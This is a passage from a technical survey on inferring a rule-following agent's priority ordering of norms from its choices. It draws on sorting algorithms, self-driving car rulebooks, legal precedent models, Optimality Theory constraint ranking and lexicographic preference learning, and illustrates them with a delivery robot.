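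Huang and colleagues get round this by predicting the winner of each unseen conflict from the average positions of the two rules in the remaining orderings. A wrong prediction eliminates at least 1/e of those orderings, about 37 per cent, so there can't be many wrong predictions. The difficulty is to avoid testing too many predictions that turn out to be right. Their algorithm manages this and, with high probability, uses a number of comparisons proportional to n^1.5 log n, whereas an observer who checks every pair needs n(n − 1)/2.

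In *Stochastic and Worst-Case Generalized Sorting Revisited*, Kuszmaul and Narayanan (2021) have the learner test random pairs until the results are rarely surprising. The learner then uses its predictions in an earlier procedure by Lu and colleagues, which sorts with about n log n + w comparisons if w of the predictions are wrong. The total number of comparisons is lower when few pairs can conflict.

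The newest paper, *Generalized Sorting via Four-Cycles* (Behnezhad and Ferrante, 2026), shows how to infer more from each surprise. Suppose the learner expects rules A and U each to outrank both B and V. Conflicts confirm that A outranks V and U outranks B, but show that V outranks U. The order is then A, V, U, B, so the learner knows that A outranks B without testing that pair. A single group of four rules saves only one test, but if most pairs can conflict, the same surprise belongs to many such groups, and one round of tests on pairs that include U or V settles many other pairs.

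All three papers assume that every pair of rules adjacent in the order can conflict, so that the order is recoverable in principle. This assumption also gives the learner much of the answer. Banerjee and Richards (2015), in *Sorting Under 1-∞ Cost Model*, point out that if it holds and n items have only n − 1 comparable pairs, those pairs must be the adjacent ones. The graph then shows the whole sequence, and a single comparison reveals which end is the top. The assumption also explains why Kuszmaul and Narayanan find that sparse random graphs can be easier to sort than complete ones.

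It is hard to see who could make such a promise for norms, because the manufacturer chose the robot's ordering, the town determines which rules conflict, and nothing links the two. Without the promise, the learner can only aim to find every ranking that the possible conflicts can reveal. This can take many observations. Suppose ten rules divide into five for safety and five for convenience, every safety rule can conflict with every convenience rule, and no two rules in the same group conflict. If safety always wins, none of the 25 outcomes follows from the others, so the learner has to see them all. Even then, 5! × 5! = 14,400 orderings remain possible. Huang and colleagues use a graph of this form to show that, without the promise, the number of comparisons can grow with n².

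Banerjee and Richards get a good result without the promise when few pairs are missing. They look for large sets of items in which every pair is comparable, sort those sets, and use the middle items to divide up the rest. Manas (2025), in *Sorting with constraints*, shows that the number of missing pairs matters less than how they cluster. His bound depends on the size of the largest set of rules in which no two can conflict. For the street and warehouse lists, nine pairs are missing, but this set has only two members, one from each list. Everything that conflicts can reveal about those six rules can therefore be learned from few conflicts, though 20 orderings remain possible afterward.

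| Result | Every adjacent pair can conflict? | Comparisons, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Assumed | n^1.5 log n |
| Kuszmaul and Narayanan, any graph with m edges | Assumed | √(mn) log n |
| Kuszmaul and Narayanan, other pairs present at random with probability p | Assumed | n log(np), on average |
| Behnezhad and Ferrante | Assumed | (n log n)^(4/3) |
| Banerjee and Richards, q pairs missing | Not assumed | (q + n) log n |
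| Manas, at most ω rules with no conflict among them | Not assumed | nω log n |

These formulas describe how the number of comparisons grows for long lists, and they are a poor guide for ten or twenty rules. Even for 200 rules, setting the unknown constants to 1 and using natural logarithms gives about 11,000 comparisons for Behnezhad and Ferrante's method and about the same for Kuszmaul and Narayanan's on a complete graph, while testing every pair takes 19,900. For a realistic list of norms, it is probably best to test every pair that can be tested.

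The algorithms also assume that each comparison has a winner. Jiang, Wang and colleagues study a version in which the true ordering may be partial and a query can return "unranked". An observer can't learn that two rules are unranked from the robot's behaviour, but can learn it by asking the manufacturer.

### Rulebooks

Some designers leave priorities open on purpose. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes how the self-driving car company nuTonomy specified what its cars should do. A rulebook is a set of rules with a ranking that may be incomplete. Each rule measures how badly an outcome violates it, such as how long the car stayed above the speed limit. Outcome A is at least as good as outcome B if, for every rule that A violates more than B does, there is a higher-ranked rule that A violates less.

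Their example is a car with an obstacle in its lane. The car can stay behind the obstacle, squeeze past inside the lane but closer to the obstacle than it should be, or swing across the lane boundary and pass at a safe distance, by a shorter or a longer route. The rulebook ranks getting past the obstacle highest and taking a short route lowest. Keeping to the lane and keeping clear of obstacles both fall in between, and they are not ranked against each other. The rulebook therefore ranks staying behind the obstacle last and the shorter swing above the longer one, but it does not rank squeezing past against swinging out.

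In a rulebook without ties, outcome A beats outcome B exactly when A beats B under every linear extension, meaning every way of completing the ranking. The partial ordering has two linear extensions, one with the lane rule above the clearance rule and one with the reverse. Both put staying put last and the short swing above the long one, but they disagree about squeezing past. In general, if some rule favours B and no higher rule favours A, we can build a linear extension in which B wins, because that rule or a higher one that also favours B decides.

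But a car on the road has to pick a route, so developers add rankings until the order is total. In Censi and colleagues' planning experiments, the car with lane keeping ranked higher stays in its lane and passes close to a parked vehicle, while the car with clearance ranked higher crosses the line. An observer can learn from this which rule is ranked higher in each car, but the developers chose that ranking, and the rulebook permits both. If two manufacturers completed the same rulebook differently, the pooled data from their cars would be inconsistent.

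Developers can also fill a gap in a way that matches no linear extension. A rulebook distinguishes rules that aren't ranked against each other from rules of equal rank, and developers can merge rules of equal rank into one, for example by taking a weighted sum of their violations. Censi and colleagues do this for a car that has to change lanes near a junction. The merged rule adds how close to the junction the car changes lanes to a constant times how sharply it turns, and the route depends on the constant. Because the car trades one rule off against the other, an observer who assumed strict priority between them might find that no ordering fits.

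The production rulebooks had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimate that full coverage of the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore, down to not scaring farm animals, would take about 200 rules in about a dozen ranked groups. If the groups were equal in size, ranking them would settle about 92 per cent of the 19,900 pairs of rules. But to learn a total ordering, an observer needs the order of every adjacent pair. Any total ordering that respects the groups has 199 adjacent pairs, and the group ranking settles only the 11 that cross from one group to the next, leaving 188 for the observer to learn.

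Rules in the same group may be the right ones to leave unranked, if they matter about equally and mistakes among them do little harm. Censi and colleagues want national or global regulation to set the priorities that concern safety and liability, after public debate, and manufacturers to set the rest. They also admit that, apart from human safety at the top, the ranking of the groups is open to discussion.

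### Precedent as a source of priorities

Courts start with few explicit priorities and add to them as they decide cases. The philosopher John Horty has two formal models of this process. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) sets them out for disputes between a plaintiff and a defendant, in which each relevant fact, or factor, favours one side. In the reason model, a precedent consists of the factors present, the outcome, and the court's reason, which is a set of factors that the court judged enough to outweigh everything on the other side.

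The paper's example has two precedents written in symbols. To make them concrete, suppose each is a case in which a resident sues the delivery robot's operator. Damage, noise and a night-time visit support the resident's side, and an urgent parcel and an invitation onto the property support the operator's.

1. The robot came at night and did damage, with an urgent parcel and an invitation. The court finds for the resident because of the damage.
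2. The robot was noisy, again with an urgent parcel and an invitation. The court finds for the operator because of the invitation.

The first decision ranks damage above urgency and invitation, even taken together. The second ranks invitation above noise. In a new case, the robot did damage by day while carrying an urgent parcel, and nobody had invited it. Finding for the operator would mean ranking urgency above damage, which contradicts the first decision, so the court must find for the resident.

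In another new case, the robot is noisy at night on a property it has been invited onto. The precedents rank invitation above noise, but neither settles whether noise and night together outweigh an invitation. The court may decide either way as long as it gives a suitable reason. If it finds for the resident, the reason can't be the noise alone. Its decision then binds later courts.

Because reasons are sets of factors, an invitation could outrank noise and night separately but be outranked by the two combined. This could also happen if each factor had a weight, but not under a strict priority ordering of single rules.

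Horty's other model, the result model, does not use the court's stated reason. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) describes it as a fortiori reasoning, in which a precedent settles a new case if every difference between the cases makes the new case at least as strong for the side that won the precedent. Under this model the daytime damage case is open, because the missing invitation makes it stronger for the resident than the first precedent, but the missing night-time visit makes it weaker.

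Three factors for the resident give seven possible combinations, and two for the operator give three, so there are 21 possible disputes in which each side has at least one factor in its favour. The two precedents settle 14 of these under the reason model and 7 under the result model. An observer who sees the court's decisions without its reasons can use only the result model, and is in much the same position as someone who watches the robot choose between options that differ on several rules. The outcome of the first case shows that damage and night together were enough, but only the stated reason shows that damage alone would have been enough.

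Precedents can also contradict each other. In an example from *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models*, a court finds for the defendant even though the case has more factors for the plaintiff and fewer for the defendant than an earlier case that the plaintiff won. Both precedents can then apply to a third case and require opposite outcomes. No ranking of reasons fits both decisions, so an observer would need to know which court or period to trust.

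### Acting on a partial ordering

An agent that has learned only part of an ordering, or whose ordering is itself partial, still has to act. The cautious policy is to act only when every ordering consistent with what it knows gives the same answer. If the courier's robot must either leave the pavement or both injure someone and block a fire exit, leaving the pavement is the right choice under all 20 orderings. At the loading bay, it must either leave the pavement or block the fire exit, and the answer depends on the ordering, as it does for any conflict between one street rule and one warehouse rule. Waiting doesn't avoid the problem, because it has consequences too. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* encounters the same problem with Horty's theory of default rules, in which several acceptable outcomes can remain and the agent needs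 a further way to choose.

Defaults help with a related problem, which is how to treat an action the user has said nothing about. Olson and colleagues built a conversational agent that treats such actions as either forbidden or permitted. They recommend forbidding sensitive acts, such as sharing a user's information, and permitting simple ones, such as walking. Defaults work here because the agent can always decline to act, but they can't settle a conflict in which every option breaks a rule.

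Averaging over the consistent orderings nearly always produces an answer. Of the 20 orderings, 16 put the fire exits above the pavement, and 19 put injury above saving the battery. These majorities come entirely from assuming that all 20 orderings are equally likely, so they aren't evidence of the robot's priorities. If we assume instead that the manufacturer put one whole list above the other, and we have no idea which, the odds are even in both cases. We might still trust the 19 out of 20 because we already believe that injuries matter more than batteries, but that belief did not come from the robot's behaviour.

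Following the majority of orderings also leaves out how much harm a mistake would do. If blocking a fire exit could kill someone and standing in the road would only annoy drivers, the robot should keep the exit clear even if most orderings favoured the pavement. To work that out, it needs to know how bad each violation is, which a ranking doesn't include.

Asking someone who knows is better when there is time. Completing the robot's ordering takes up to five questions, but resolving the conflict in the loading bay takes only one, about the two rules involved. A self-driving car, however, may have to decide in a split second, so someone has to foresee the conflict and ask in advance. The manufacturer may also reply that it never ranked those two rules. The question then is what the ranking should be, which can't be determined from data about the robot.

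Courts can't refuse to decide, so they choose within the limits of precedent and treat the choice as binding afterwards. A robot could similarly toss a coin at the loading bay, record the result and stick to it. Its behaviour would then be consistent, and an observer would eventually learn a total ordering from it. But the order in which cases arrived and a few coin tosses would have determined part of that ordering. A second robot with the same original rules might record the opposite ranking, and then no single ordering would fit the behaviour of both.

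## Conflicts among several rules at once: constraint ranking in linguistics

The sorting results concern conflicts between two rules, but many real conflicts involve more. On Wednesday's crowded street, for example, the pavement rule conflicted with both punctuality and quiet. Linguists have worked out in detail what an observer can learn from the choices made in such conflicts, because one influential theory of grammar uses these choices as evidence.

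Optimality Theory, which Alan Prince and Paul Smolensky set out in 1993, treats a grammar as a list of constraints in strict order of priority. One constraint might forbid syllables that end in a consonant, and another might forbid adding vowels to a word. The constraints often conflict, so a grammatical pronunciation can break several of them. This order determines which of a word's possible pronunciations, called candidates, is grammatical.

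Japanese speakers pronounce the English word "milk" as "miruku". Keeping the word as it is would leave consonants at the end of a syllable, and dropping those consonants would lose part of the word. Japanese speakers add vowels instead, so adding a vowel must rank as a lesser fault than ending a syllable with those consonants or dropping them.

In this theory, all languages share the same constraints and differ only in how they rank them. Eisner (2000), in *Easy and Hard Constraint Ranking in Optimality Theory*, therefore assumes that a learner already knows the constraints and only has to find their order. The delivery robot's observer has the same problem. The main differences are that violations of a linguistic constraint are counted, and that a word can have a great many candidates, while the robot usually had two routes.

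### Ranking conditions

Prince's *Entailed Ranking Arguments* (2002) introduced the elementary ranking condition, a notation for what one comparison between a winner and a loser reveals about the ranking. Each rule gets a W if it favours the winner, an L if it favours the loser, and an e if it treats them equally. At least one rule with a W must outrank every rule with an L.

If we list the robot's rules in the order injury, land, pavement, punctuality, quiet, Tuesday's choice to wait behind the scaffolding is (e, e, W, L, e), and Wednesday's choice to stay on the crowded pavement is (e, e, W, L, L). Monday's choice of the pavement over the garden has Ws but no L, so it reveals nothing about how the rules are ranked. Linguists say that the pavement route "harmonically bounds" the garden route, meaning that the garden route loses under every ranking.

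One condition entails another if every ordering that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. We can weaken a condition by changing an L to an e or a W, or an e to a W, as long as at least one L remains. Wednesday's condition therefore entails Tuesday's, so an observer who saw Wednesday's choice first would learn nothing more about the ordering from Tuesday's.

Some conclusions follow only from several conditions together, and Prince's fusion operation finds them. The fused condition has an L for every rule that has an L in any of the conditions, an e for every rule that has an e in all of them, and a W for the rest. Suppose the robot had taken the road on Wednesday, giving (e, e, L, W, W). Fusing this with Tuesday's condition gives (e, e, L, L, W), so quiet outranks both pavement and punctuality.

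Riggle (2009), in *The Complexity of Ranking Hypotheses in Optimality Theory*, gives a less obvious example, which works for the robot as follows:

- Pavement or land outranks quiet.
- Land or punctuality outranks pavement.
- Pavement or quiet outranks punctuality.

The first condition means that quiet can't be the highest of the four rules, the second excludes pavement, and the third excludes punctuality. Land must therefore outrank the other three, even though no single condition settles the order of any pair. Fusing the conditions gives the same result.

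Fusion also detects contradictions, because fusing contradictory conditions produces a condition with Ls and no Ws. Suppose three choices show that pavement or quiet outranks punctuality, that punctuality or quiet outranks pavement, and that pavement or punctuality outranks quiet. Any two of these are compatible, but if all three hold, no rule can be the highest. An observer who checked the robot's choices only in pairs would miss the contradiction.

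### Which conflicts reveal most

Taken alone, pavement, punctuality and quiet have six possible orderings. If the robot stays on the pavement on Wednesday, pavement must come first, and two orderings remain. If it takes the road, pavement must not come first, and four remain. The same situation can therefore rule out either four orderings or two, depending on what the robot does.

If w rules favour the chosen option and l rules favour the other, a fraction w/(w + l) of all orderings fit the choice, because the highest-ranked of these rules decides it and each rule is highest in an equal share of the orderings. For example, a tenth of the orderings fit the choice if one rule prevails against nine others, and nine tenths fit if it loses.

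A learner who starts with no information should therefore choose conflicts with equal numbers of rules on each side, which always eliminate half of the orderings. A conflict between two single rules already does this, so adding rules doesn't make the first conflict more informative. It also can't reduce the 22 conflicts needed in the worst case for ten rules. That minimum assumes only that each conflict has two possible answers, which is still true when several rules are involved, and two-rule conflicts already achieve it.

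Later, the best conflict depends on what the learner already knows. After Tuesday, 60 of the robot's 120 orderings remained. Wednesday's conflict could reduce them to 40 or 20. A conflict between punctuality and quiet could do the same, leaving 40 if the robot favoured quiet and 20 if it favoured punctuality.

A conflict between injury and land would be a better choice than either, because Tuesday's answer gives no information about those two rules, and 30 orderings would remain whatever the robot did.

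The adjacent pairs still determine whether the observer can recover the whole ordering, but the requirement is stricter. For each adjacent pair, the data must include a comparison in which those two rules favour opposite options and no higher-ranked rule favours either. Without such a comparison, swapping the pair would change none of the answers. If every adjacent pair has one, the observer can settle the pairs in turn, starting from the bottom of the ordering. Lower-ranked rules may favour either option, because the observer already knows they rank too low to explain the choice.

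Each comparison can do this for only one adjacent pair, so a teacher still needs n − 1 comparisons. But a choice among several options gives one comparison for each rejected option. If each of the robot's rules is either kept or broken, two choices can reveal an ordering of any length. With five rules, for example, the robot keeps the first, third and fifth in one choice and breaks the other two, which can reveal that the first outranks the second and the third outranks the fourth. In the other choice, it keeps the second and fourth and breaks the rest, which can reveal that the second outranks the third and the fourth outranks the fifth. If a rule can be broken more than once and each violation counts, one choice can be enough. The chosen option breaks every rule once, and each rejected option breaks one rule twice, the next rule not at all, and the others once.

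An observer who can't choose the situations may have to wait much longer than in the two-rule case. Suppose ten rules each independently favour one option, favour the other, or treat them equally, with probability one third each. The top two rules favour opposite options in two ninths of comparisons. To learn the order of the bottom two, the observer needs a comparison where those two conflict and all eight rules above them are neutral, which happens only about once in 29,500 comparisons. When every comparison was a conflict between exactly two rules, learning the whole ordering took an average of 127 comparisons.

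### When the remaining orderings are not a partial ordering

Two-rule conflicts always leave a partial ordering, and the consistent orderings are its linear extensions. Conflicts among several rules can leave something else. If the robot takes the road on Wednesday, we know that punctuality or quiet outranks pavement. The four remaining orderings of these rules are:

- punctuality, quiet, pavement
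- punctuality, pavement, quiet
- quiet, punctuality, pavement
- quiet, pavement, punctuality

Every pair appears in both orders somewhere in this list. A partial ordering would therefore have to leave every pair unranked, and so would allow all six orderings, including the two with pavement first. The observer has ruled those two out, but no chart of pairwise rankings can show that.

In *Erc Sets and Antimatroids*, Merchant and Riggle (2012) prove that the right structure is an antimatroid, a generalization of a partial ordering. It lists the sets of rules that could fill the top places, rather than which rules outrank which. In this example, punctuality or quiet could fill the top place, but pavement could not. Any two of the three rules could fill the top two places.

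An antimatroid is a list of sets, here sets of rules, with two properties. First, we can always add some rule to a set on the list to get another set on the list, unless it already contains every rule, and remove some rule to get another, unless it is empty. Second, if two sets are on the list, their union is too. Merchant and Riggle show that every consistent collection of ranking conditions gives an antimatroid and that every antimatroid comes from such a collection.

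The second property means that no collection of choices can narrow the possibilities to just an ordering and its reverse. Suppose an observer's records fit both "pavement, punctuality, quiet" and the reverse order. Pavement alone and quiet alone are then possible top sets, so pavement and quiet together must be one too. The records must therefore also fit the two orderings that put punctuality last.

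Conditions can also overlap, so that the second eliminates fewer orderings than it would alone. In an example from Merchant and Riggle with four constraints, one condition requires that a outrank d, and the other requires that a or b outrank both c and d. Each allows 12 of the 24 orderings, but together they allow nine, so whichever is applied second eliminates only three of the remaining 12.

Methods designed for partial orderings need separate justification here. Kahn and Saks proved that some pair always splits the remaining orderings reasonably evenly, but they proved this only for partial orderings. *Irreducible Uncertainty* (2021) reports the same kind of uncertainty about rule order in an older style of grammar, in which rules apply one after another.

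### Recursive Constraint Demotion

Listing all the orderings is impractical when there are many rules, but finding one that fits is easy. Bruce Tesar and Paul Smolensky's Recursive Constraint Demotion algorithm finds a rule with no L against it, places that rule at the top, deletes every comparison in which the rule has a W, and repeats with the remaining rules and comparisons.

Suppose the observer has four of the robot's choices:

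| Choice | Injury | Land | Pavement | Punctuality | Quiet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays on the crowded pavement, late and buzzing | e | e | W | L | L |
| Swerves into a garden, buzzing, to miss a cyclist | W | L | e | e | L |
| Takes the road and is on time, instead of a slow pavement on private land | e | W | L | W | e |
| Sounds its buzzer to clear a path and is on time | e | e | e | W | L |

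The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Injury is the only rule without an L, so it goes first. This explains the choice with the cyclist, which the algorithm deletes.
2. Land had its only L in the deleted choice, so it goes second. This explains why the robot avoided the private pavement.
3. Pavement now has no L and goes third. This explains the crowded pavement.
4. Punctuality goes fourth, which explains the buzzer.
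5. Quiet goes last.

The private pavement case was ambiguous on its own, because either the land rule or the punctuality rule could have outweighed the pavement rule. The crowded pavement case shows that the punctuality rule ranks below the pavement rule, so the land rule must have outweighed the pavement rule in the private pavement case.

The method works because the highest rule in any consistent ordering can't have an L, since no higher rule could outweigh its preference. If two or more rules are available at some step, any of them can go next, and each sequence of choices gives a different consistent ordering. So only one ordering fits the data if and only if a single rule is available at every step. Without the buzzer choice, both punctuality and quiet would be available at step 4, leaving two orderings. If rules remain but every one has an L, no ordering fits the data, so the robot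 isn't following a fixed strict ordering of these rules.

Tesar and Smolensky's version places all the available rules in one layer. This is convenient, but readers can mistake the layers for rankings. After Tuesday's choice alone, the algorithm would put punctuality in the lower layer and the other four rules in the upper one, although the robot has not shown that quiet outranks punctuality. Brasoveanu and Prince describe the algorithm as a simplification of their own method, Fusional Reduction, and say that the simplification loses information. Fusional Reduction identifies the ranking conditions that the data require, not just an ordering that fits.

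A learner can also use the algorithm to make predictions, running it again after each mistake. According to Riggle, such a learner makes at most (k² − k)/2 mistakes with k rules. All the rules start in the top layer. Each mistake moves at least one rule down by at least one layer, and no rule falls below its true position. The top rule can't move, the next can move down once, and so on, so there can be at most 0 + 1 + … + (k − 1) = (k² − k)/2 downward moves, and therefore at most that many mistakes.

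For ten rules, the limit is 45 mistakes. The halving algorithm makes at most 21 when there are two options, but it has to compute what most of the consistent orderings predict. Recursive Constraint Demotion needs much less computation. Eisner shows that, once the comparisons are in a table, its running time grows at most in proportion to the number of rules times the number of comparisons.

### How many random comparisons are enough

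Section 1's example with three rules had a VC dimension of 2, meaning that the orderings allowed every combination of answers to at most two of the questions. Riggle proves that the VC dimension for k rules is k − 1, even when the questions involve several rules at once.

It is at least k − 1 because we can number the rules and ask whether rule 1 outranks rule 2, whether rule 2 outranks rule 3, and so on. These k − 1 questions can receive every combination of answers, since the answers never form a circle. Riggle proves that it is no larger by showing that whenever a set of questions can receive every combination of answers, we can remove one question and one rule, and the remaining questions still can. Repeating this leaves two rules, which allow only one question, so k rules allow at most k − 1 questions.

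This limit also applies to broad questions. For example, the answers to "does pavement or punctuality outrank quiet?" and "does pavement or quiet outrank punctuality?" can't both be no, because quiet and punctuality would each have to rank highest of the three.

The VC dimension gives a bound on the number of random examples that are enough for PAC learning. With d = k − 1, the bound that Riggle takes from earlier work by Blumer and colleagues is

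m = (4/ε) × (d ln(12/ε) + ln(2/δ)), rounded up.

Here ε is the acceptable error rate and δ is the acceptable chance of exceeding it. The bound holds for any distribution of examples and any learner whose ordering fits all the examples seen, so it covers Recursive Constraint Demotion. For ten rules, an error rate of 10 per cent and a 5 per cent chance of exceeding it, the bound is about 1,870 comparisons.

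A simpler argument gives a much smaller number. Suppose an ordering is wrong on more than a fraction ε of comparisons. The chance that it correctly predicts m random ones is less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are k! orderings, so the chance that any such bad ordering survives is at most k! × e^(−εm). To bring this down to δ, it is enough to have

m = (ln k! + ln(1/δ))/ε.

For the same ten rules, ln k! is about 15.1 and ln(1/δ) is about 3.0, so about 180 comparisons are enough.

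| Rules | VC bound | Bound from counting orderings |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,870 | 180 |
| 20 | 3,790 | 450 |
| 200 | 38,300 | 8,660 |

Riggle rightly presents the VC result as an improvement in growth, from k log k to k. But at this error rate, each additional rule adds about 191 comparisons to the VC bound, while in the bound from counting orderings, the tenth rule adds 23 and the 200th adds 53. The VC bound becomes the smaller one only at around 560 million rules. Its proof also has to work for infinite sets of hypotheses, so it allows for far more possibilities than there are orderings. With a VC dimension of 9, the general theory allows more than 10²³ patterns of answers to 1,870 questions, but ten rules have only 3.6 million orderings, so they can produce at most 3.6 million patterns.

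Both figures are upper bounds, so a learner may need fewer comparisons. They also apply to making predictions, not to recovering the exact ranking. In the example where ten rules each favour one option, the other or neither at random, 180 comparisons would rarely reveal the order of the bottom two rules.

The bounds also assume that the observer knows which option each rule favours. Some models of lexicographic preference drop this assumption, so the observer has to learn the direction of each cue as well as its rank.

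### Rankings that no data can separate

Riggle's main linguistic example has five constraints on syllables:

- Do not delete sounds.
- Do not insert vowels.
- Do not insert consonants.
- Do not end a syllable with a consonant.
- Do not begin a syllable with a vowel.

These constraints can be ranked in 120 ways, but the rankings produce only 12 different languages. Rankings that produce the same language give the same pronunciation for every possible word, so a learner can't tell them apart even with unlimited data.

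The number 12 comes from how the constraints interact. If a syllable would begin with a vowel, a speaker can leave it alone, delete the vowel or insert a consonant. Each option breaks a different constraint, and the speaker chooses the one that breaks the lowest-ranked constraint, which gives three kinds of language.

If a syllable would end with a consonant, a speaker can keep the consonant, delete it or insert a vowel after it. For speakers who keep final consonants, one further ranking matters, because they still have to either delete a consonant that has no vowel to attach to or insert a vowel for it. This splits the first possibility in two, making four. Combined with the earlier three possibilities, that gives 3 × 4 = 12.

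Some of the 12 languages are produced by many more rankings than others. If the ban on deletion ranks last, speakers always delete the offending sound, so all 24 orderings of the other four constraints produce the same language. At the other extreme, only two rankings produce the language whose speakers tolerate final consonants, insert a vowel when a consonant has none, and delete vowels that would begin a syllable. Data from this language reveal the order of the bottom three constraints, but not the order of the top two, which are the bans on inserting consonants and on beginning syllables with vowels.

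Those top two constraints do conflict, since inserting a consonant breaks one and leaving the vowel at the start of the syllable breaks the other. But the speaker never has to choose between them, because deleting the vowel is better than doing either.

A safe fallback can hide a robot's priorities in the same way. Suppose the delivery robot can always stop and wait, which breaks only the lowest-ranked rule, punctuality. It will wait whenever it would otherwise break any other rule. An observer could watch it for years without learning how it ranks injury, land, pavement and quiet. Staging more conflicts would not help unless the observer found a way to make waiting break one of those rules too.

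Fewer examples are needed to predict the language, because there are only 12 languages to tell apart. By the same counting argument, 55 random words are enough for 90 per cent accuracy with 95 per cent confidence, compared with 78 if we count all 120 rankings. Riggle notes that some words are pronounced differently in each of the 12 languages. Hearing one such word is enough to identify the language, although at least two rankings always remain possible.

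### Weighted constraints

Harmonic Grammar, a related theory, gives constraints weights instead of ranks. Bane, Riggle and Sonderegger (2010) prove in *The VC dimension of constraint-based grammars* that its VC dimension is also k − 1, which they call somewhat surprising because there are infinitely many possible weightings. Weighted constraints allow "gang effects", in which several lower-weighted constraints together outweigh a higher-weighted one, as punctuality and quiet did for the weighted robot on Wednesday.

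A short argument shows why k questions are always too many. We can write each question as a list of k numbers, one for each rule, showing how many more violations the second option has than the first. By linear algebra, we can multiply the k lists by suitable numbers, not all zero, and add them up to get either a list of zeros or a list of minus ones. If the agent chooses the first option whenever the multiplier is positive and the second whenever it is negative, applying the agent's weights to the combined list should give a positive total. But weights can't be negative, so a list of zeros or minus ones can't give a positive total, and that combination of answers is impossible. The argument also covers strict priority, because suitable weights can reproduce its choices on any finite set of questions.

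The VC bound is more useful for weighted rules than for rankings, because weighted rules have no k! to put into the simpler bound. It shows that about 1,870 random comparisons are enough for ten weighted rules at the same accuracy and confidence. Bane and colleagues conclude that the complexity of learning gives no reason to prefer rankings to weights.

Enguehard, Flemming and Magri disagree in *Statistical learning theory and linguistic typology* (2018), arguing that the VC dimension is too coarse a measure. They use a newer error bound that depends on how quickly the weights decrease and how clearly the correct option wins. Strict priority corresponds to exponentially decreasing weights, which improve the bound as long as the correct option still wins as clearly.

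They also ran simulations on two sets of constraints. For syllables, strict rankings gave 12 grammars and weights gave 13 more. For vowel harmony, in which vowels in a word become more alike, strict rankings gave 37 and weights gave 26 more. The learner chose the weights that gave the widest margin in its closest comparison. On average, its errors fell faster when a strict ranking could produce the true grammar than when only weights could. This is evidence that strict priorities can be easier to learn in practice, though it comes from two small cases and one learning method. Telling from an agent's behaviour whether it uses strict rankings or weights is a separate problem.

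### Easy and hard versions of the problem

Recursive Constraint Demotion is fast when the observer has a list of comparisons. But a choice can imply a comparison with every option the agent rejected, and these may be far too many to list. A delivery route with 20 independent left-or-right decisions has 1,048,576 versions. In an example from Eisner, the candidates are strings of n zeros and ones, and a single observed string produces 2^(n − 1) conditions on one constraint.

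Eisner avoids writing out the conditions. At each step, his learner looks for a constraint that it can add to the ranking without eliminating any of the observed pronunciations. This requires a fast way to find the best candidates under a given ranking, and he shows that no method is fast in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Even checking whether one proposed ranking fits the data is coNP-complete, which roughly means it is as hard as proving that a puzzle has no solution, for any kind of puzzle whose solutions are quick to check.

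The problem gets harder still when the learner can't observe everything relevant. A child hears the sounds of a word but not where the speaker divides it into syllables, so the child may not know which constraints the pronunciation breaks. Similarly, someone watching the robot might see it cross a strip of grass without knowing who owns the grass. Deciding whether any ranking fits such data is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which computer scientists believe makes it harder again.

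These results are for the worst case, in which the constraints can be anything. They matter for an agent that plans long sequences of actions, but much less for a robot at a fork with two or three routes. Even for the robot, the observer has to know which routes were available, because a route the robot didn't take is evidence about its priorities only if the robot could have taken it.

Finding an ordering that fits the evidence may also not be enough. Magri (2010), in *Complexity of the Acquisition of Phonotactics in Optimality Theory*, gives an example with the forms "ta", "da", "rat" and "rad". A learner knows that "da" and "rat" are pronounced unchanged. Two rankings fit this evidence, but one allows "rad" and the other rules it out by changing it to "rat". Many linguists prefer the more restrictive ranking because a learner who hears only permitted words could later hear one that shows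 it is too strict, but could never hear one that shows the other is too lenient.

Magri proves that finding a ranking that fits the data and allows as few forms as possible is NP-complete when the constraints and candidates are unrestricted. A closely related version is just as hard even if no comparison has more than two constraints that favour the winner. An observer who wanted the robot's strictest possible set of priorities, permitting only what its behaviour had justified, could face the same difficulty.

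## Lexicographic preferences learned from choices

Researchers who study consumer preferences describe each option as a list of attributes. A computer might be a yellow laptop with a DVD writer. Similarly, a route might keep the pavement rule and break the punctuality rule. The learner repeatedly sees which of two options a person chooses and tries to work out the attributes' order of importance. When the attributes are norms, "kept" is always the preferred value. Preference researchers have also studied cases where the learner doesn't know which value is better, and cases where the order of importance changes with the circumstances.

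### Half the attributes against the other half

*Learning lexicographic orders* (Dombi, Imreh and Vincze, 2007) studies a learner who can ask a person to choose between any two options. *Learning conditionally lexicographic preference relations* (Booth, Chevaleyre and colleagues, 2010) illustrates the method with four attributes, A, B, C and D. One option has the preferred values of A and B, and the other has the preferred values of C and D. The most important attribute decides the choice, so if the person takes the first option, that attribute is A or B. Each question halves the candidates, so finding the most important of n attributes takes about log₂ n questions. The learner then searches for the next most important attribute, using pairs of options with the same value of the attribute already found so that it no longer affects the choice.

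For the delivery robot, the questions could go like this:

1. Injury and land against pavement, punctuality and quiet. The robot keeps the first two rules and breaks the other three, so the top rule is injury or land.
2. Injury against land. Injury is first.
3. Land and pavement against punctuality and quiet. The robot keeps land and pavement.
4. Land against pavement. Land is second.
5. Pavement against punctuality and quiet. Pavement is third.
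6. Punctuality against quiet. Punctuality is fourth.

An unlucky order of five rules would take eight questions, one more than the log₂(n!) minimum of seven. Ten rules take at most 25 questions, and the minimum is 22. Asking about many rules at once therefore saves no questions if the learner wants the whole ordering.

The halving method saves many questions if the learner mainly wants to know which rule comes first. Finding the top rule out of ten takes nine questions with two-rule conflicts, because each of the other nine rules has to lose at least once, but only four with the halving method. With 200 rules, the figures are 199 and 8.

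These questions are hard to set up for a robot. A researcher can ask a shopper about an imaginary laptop with any combination of features, but asking the robot the first question requires building a street where it can avoid both injury and private land only by leaving the pavement, arriving late and sounding its buzzer. With 200 rules, the first question would require a situation in which the robot has to break 100 of them.

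### When the preferred values are unknown

An observer may not know which setting of an attribute is preferred, such as whether the manufacturer wants the robot's lamp on or off. The observer learned nothing about priorities from Monday's choice of the pavement over the garden, because they already knew that every relevant rule favoured the pavement. Without that knowledge, they would have learned from the same choice that the most important attribute on which the routes differ favours the pavement.

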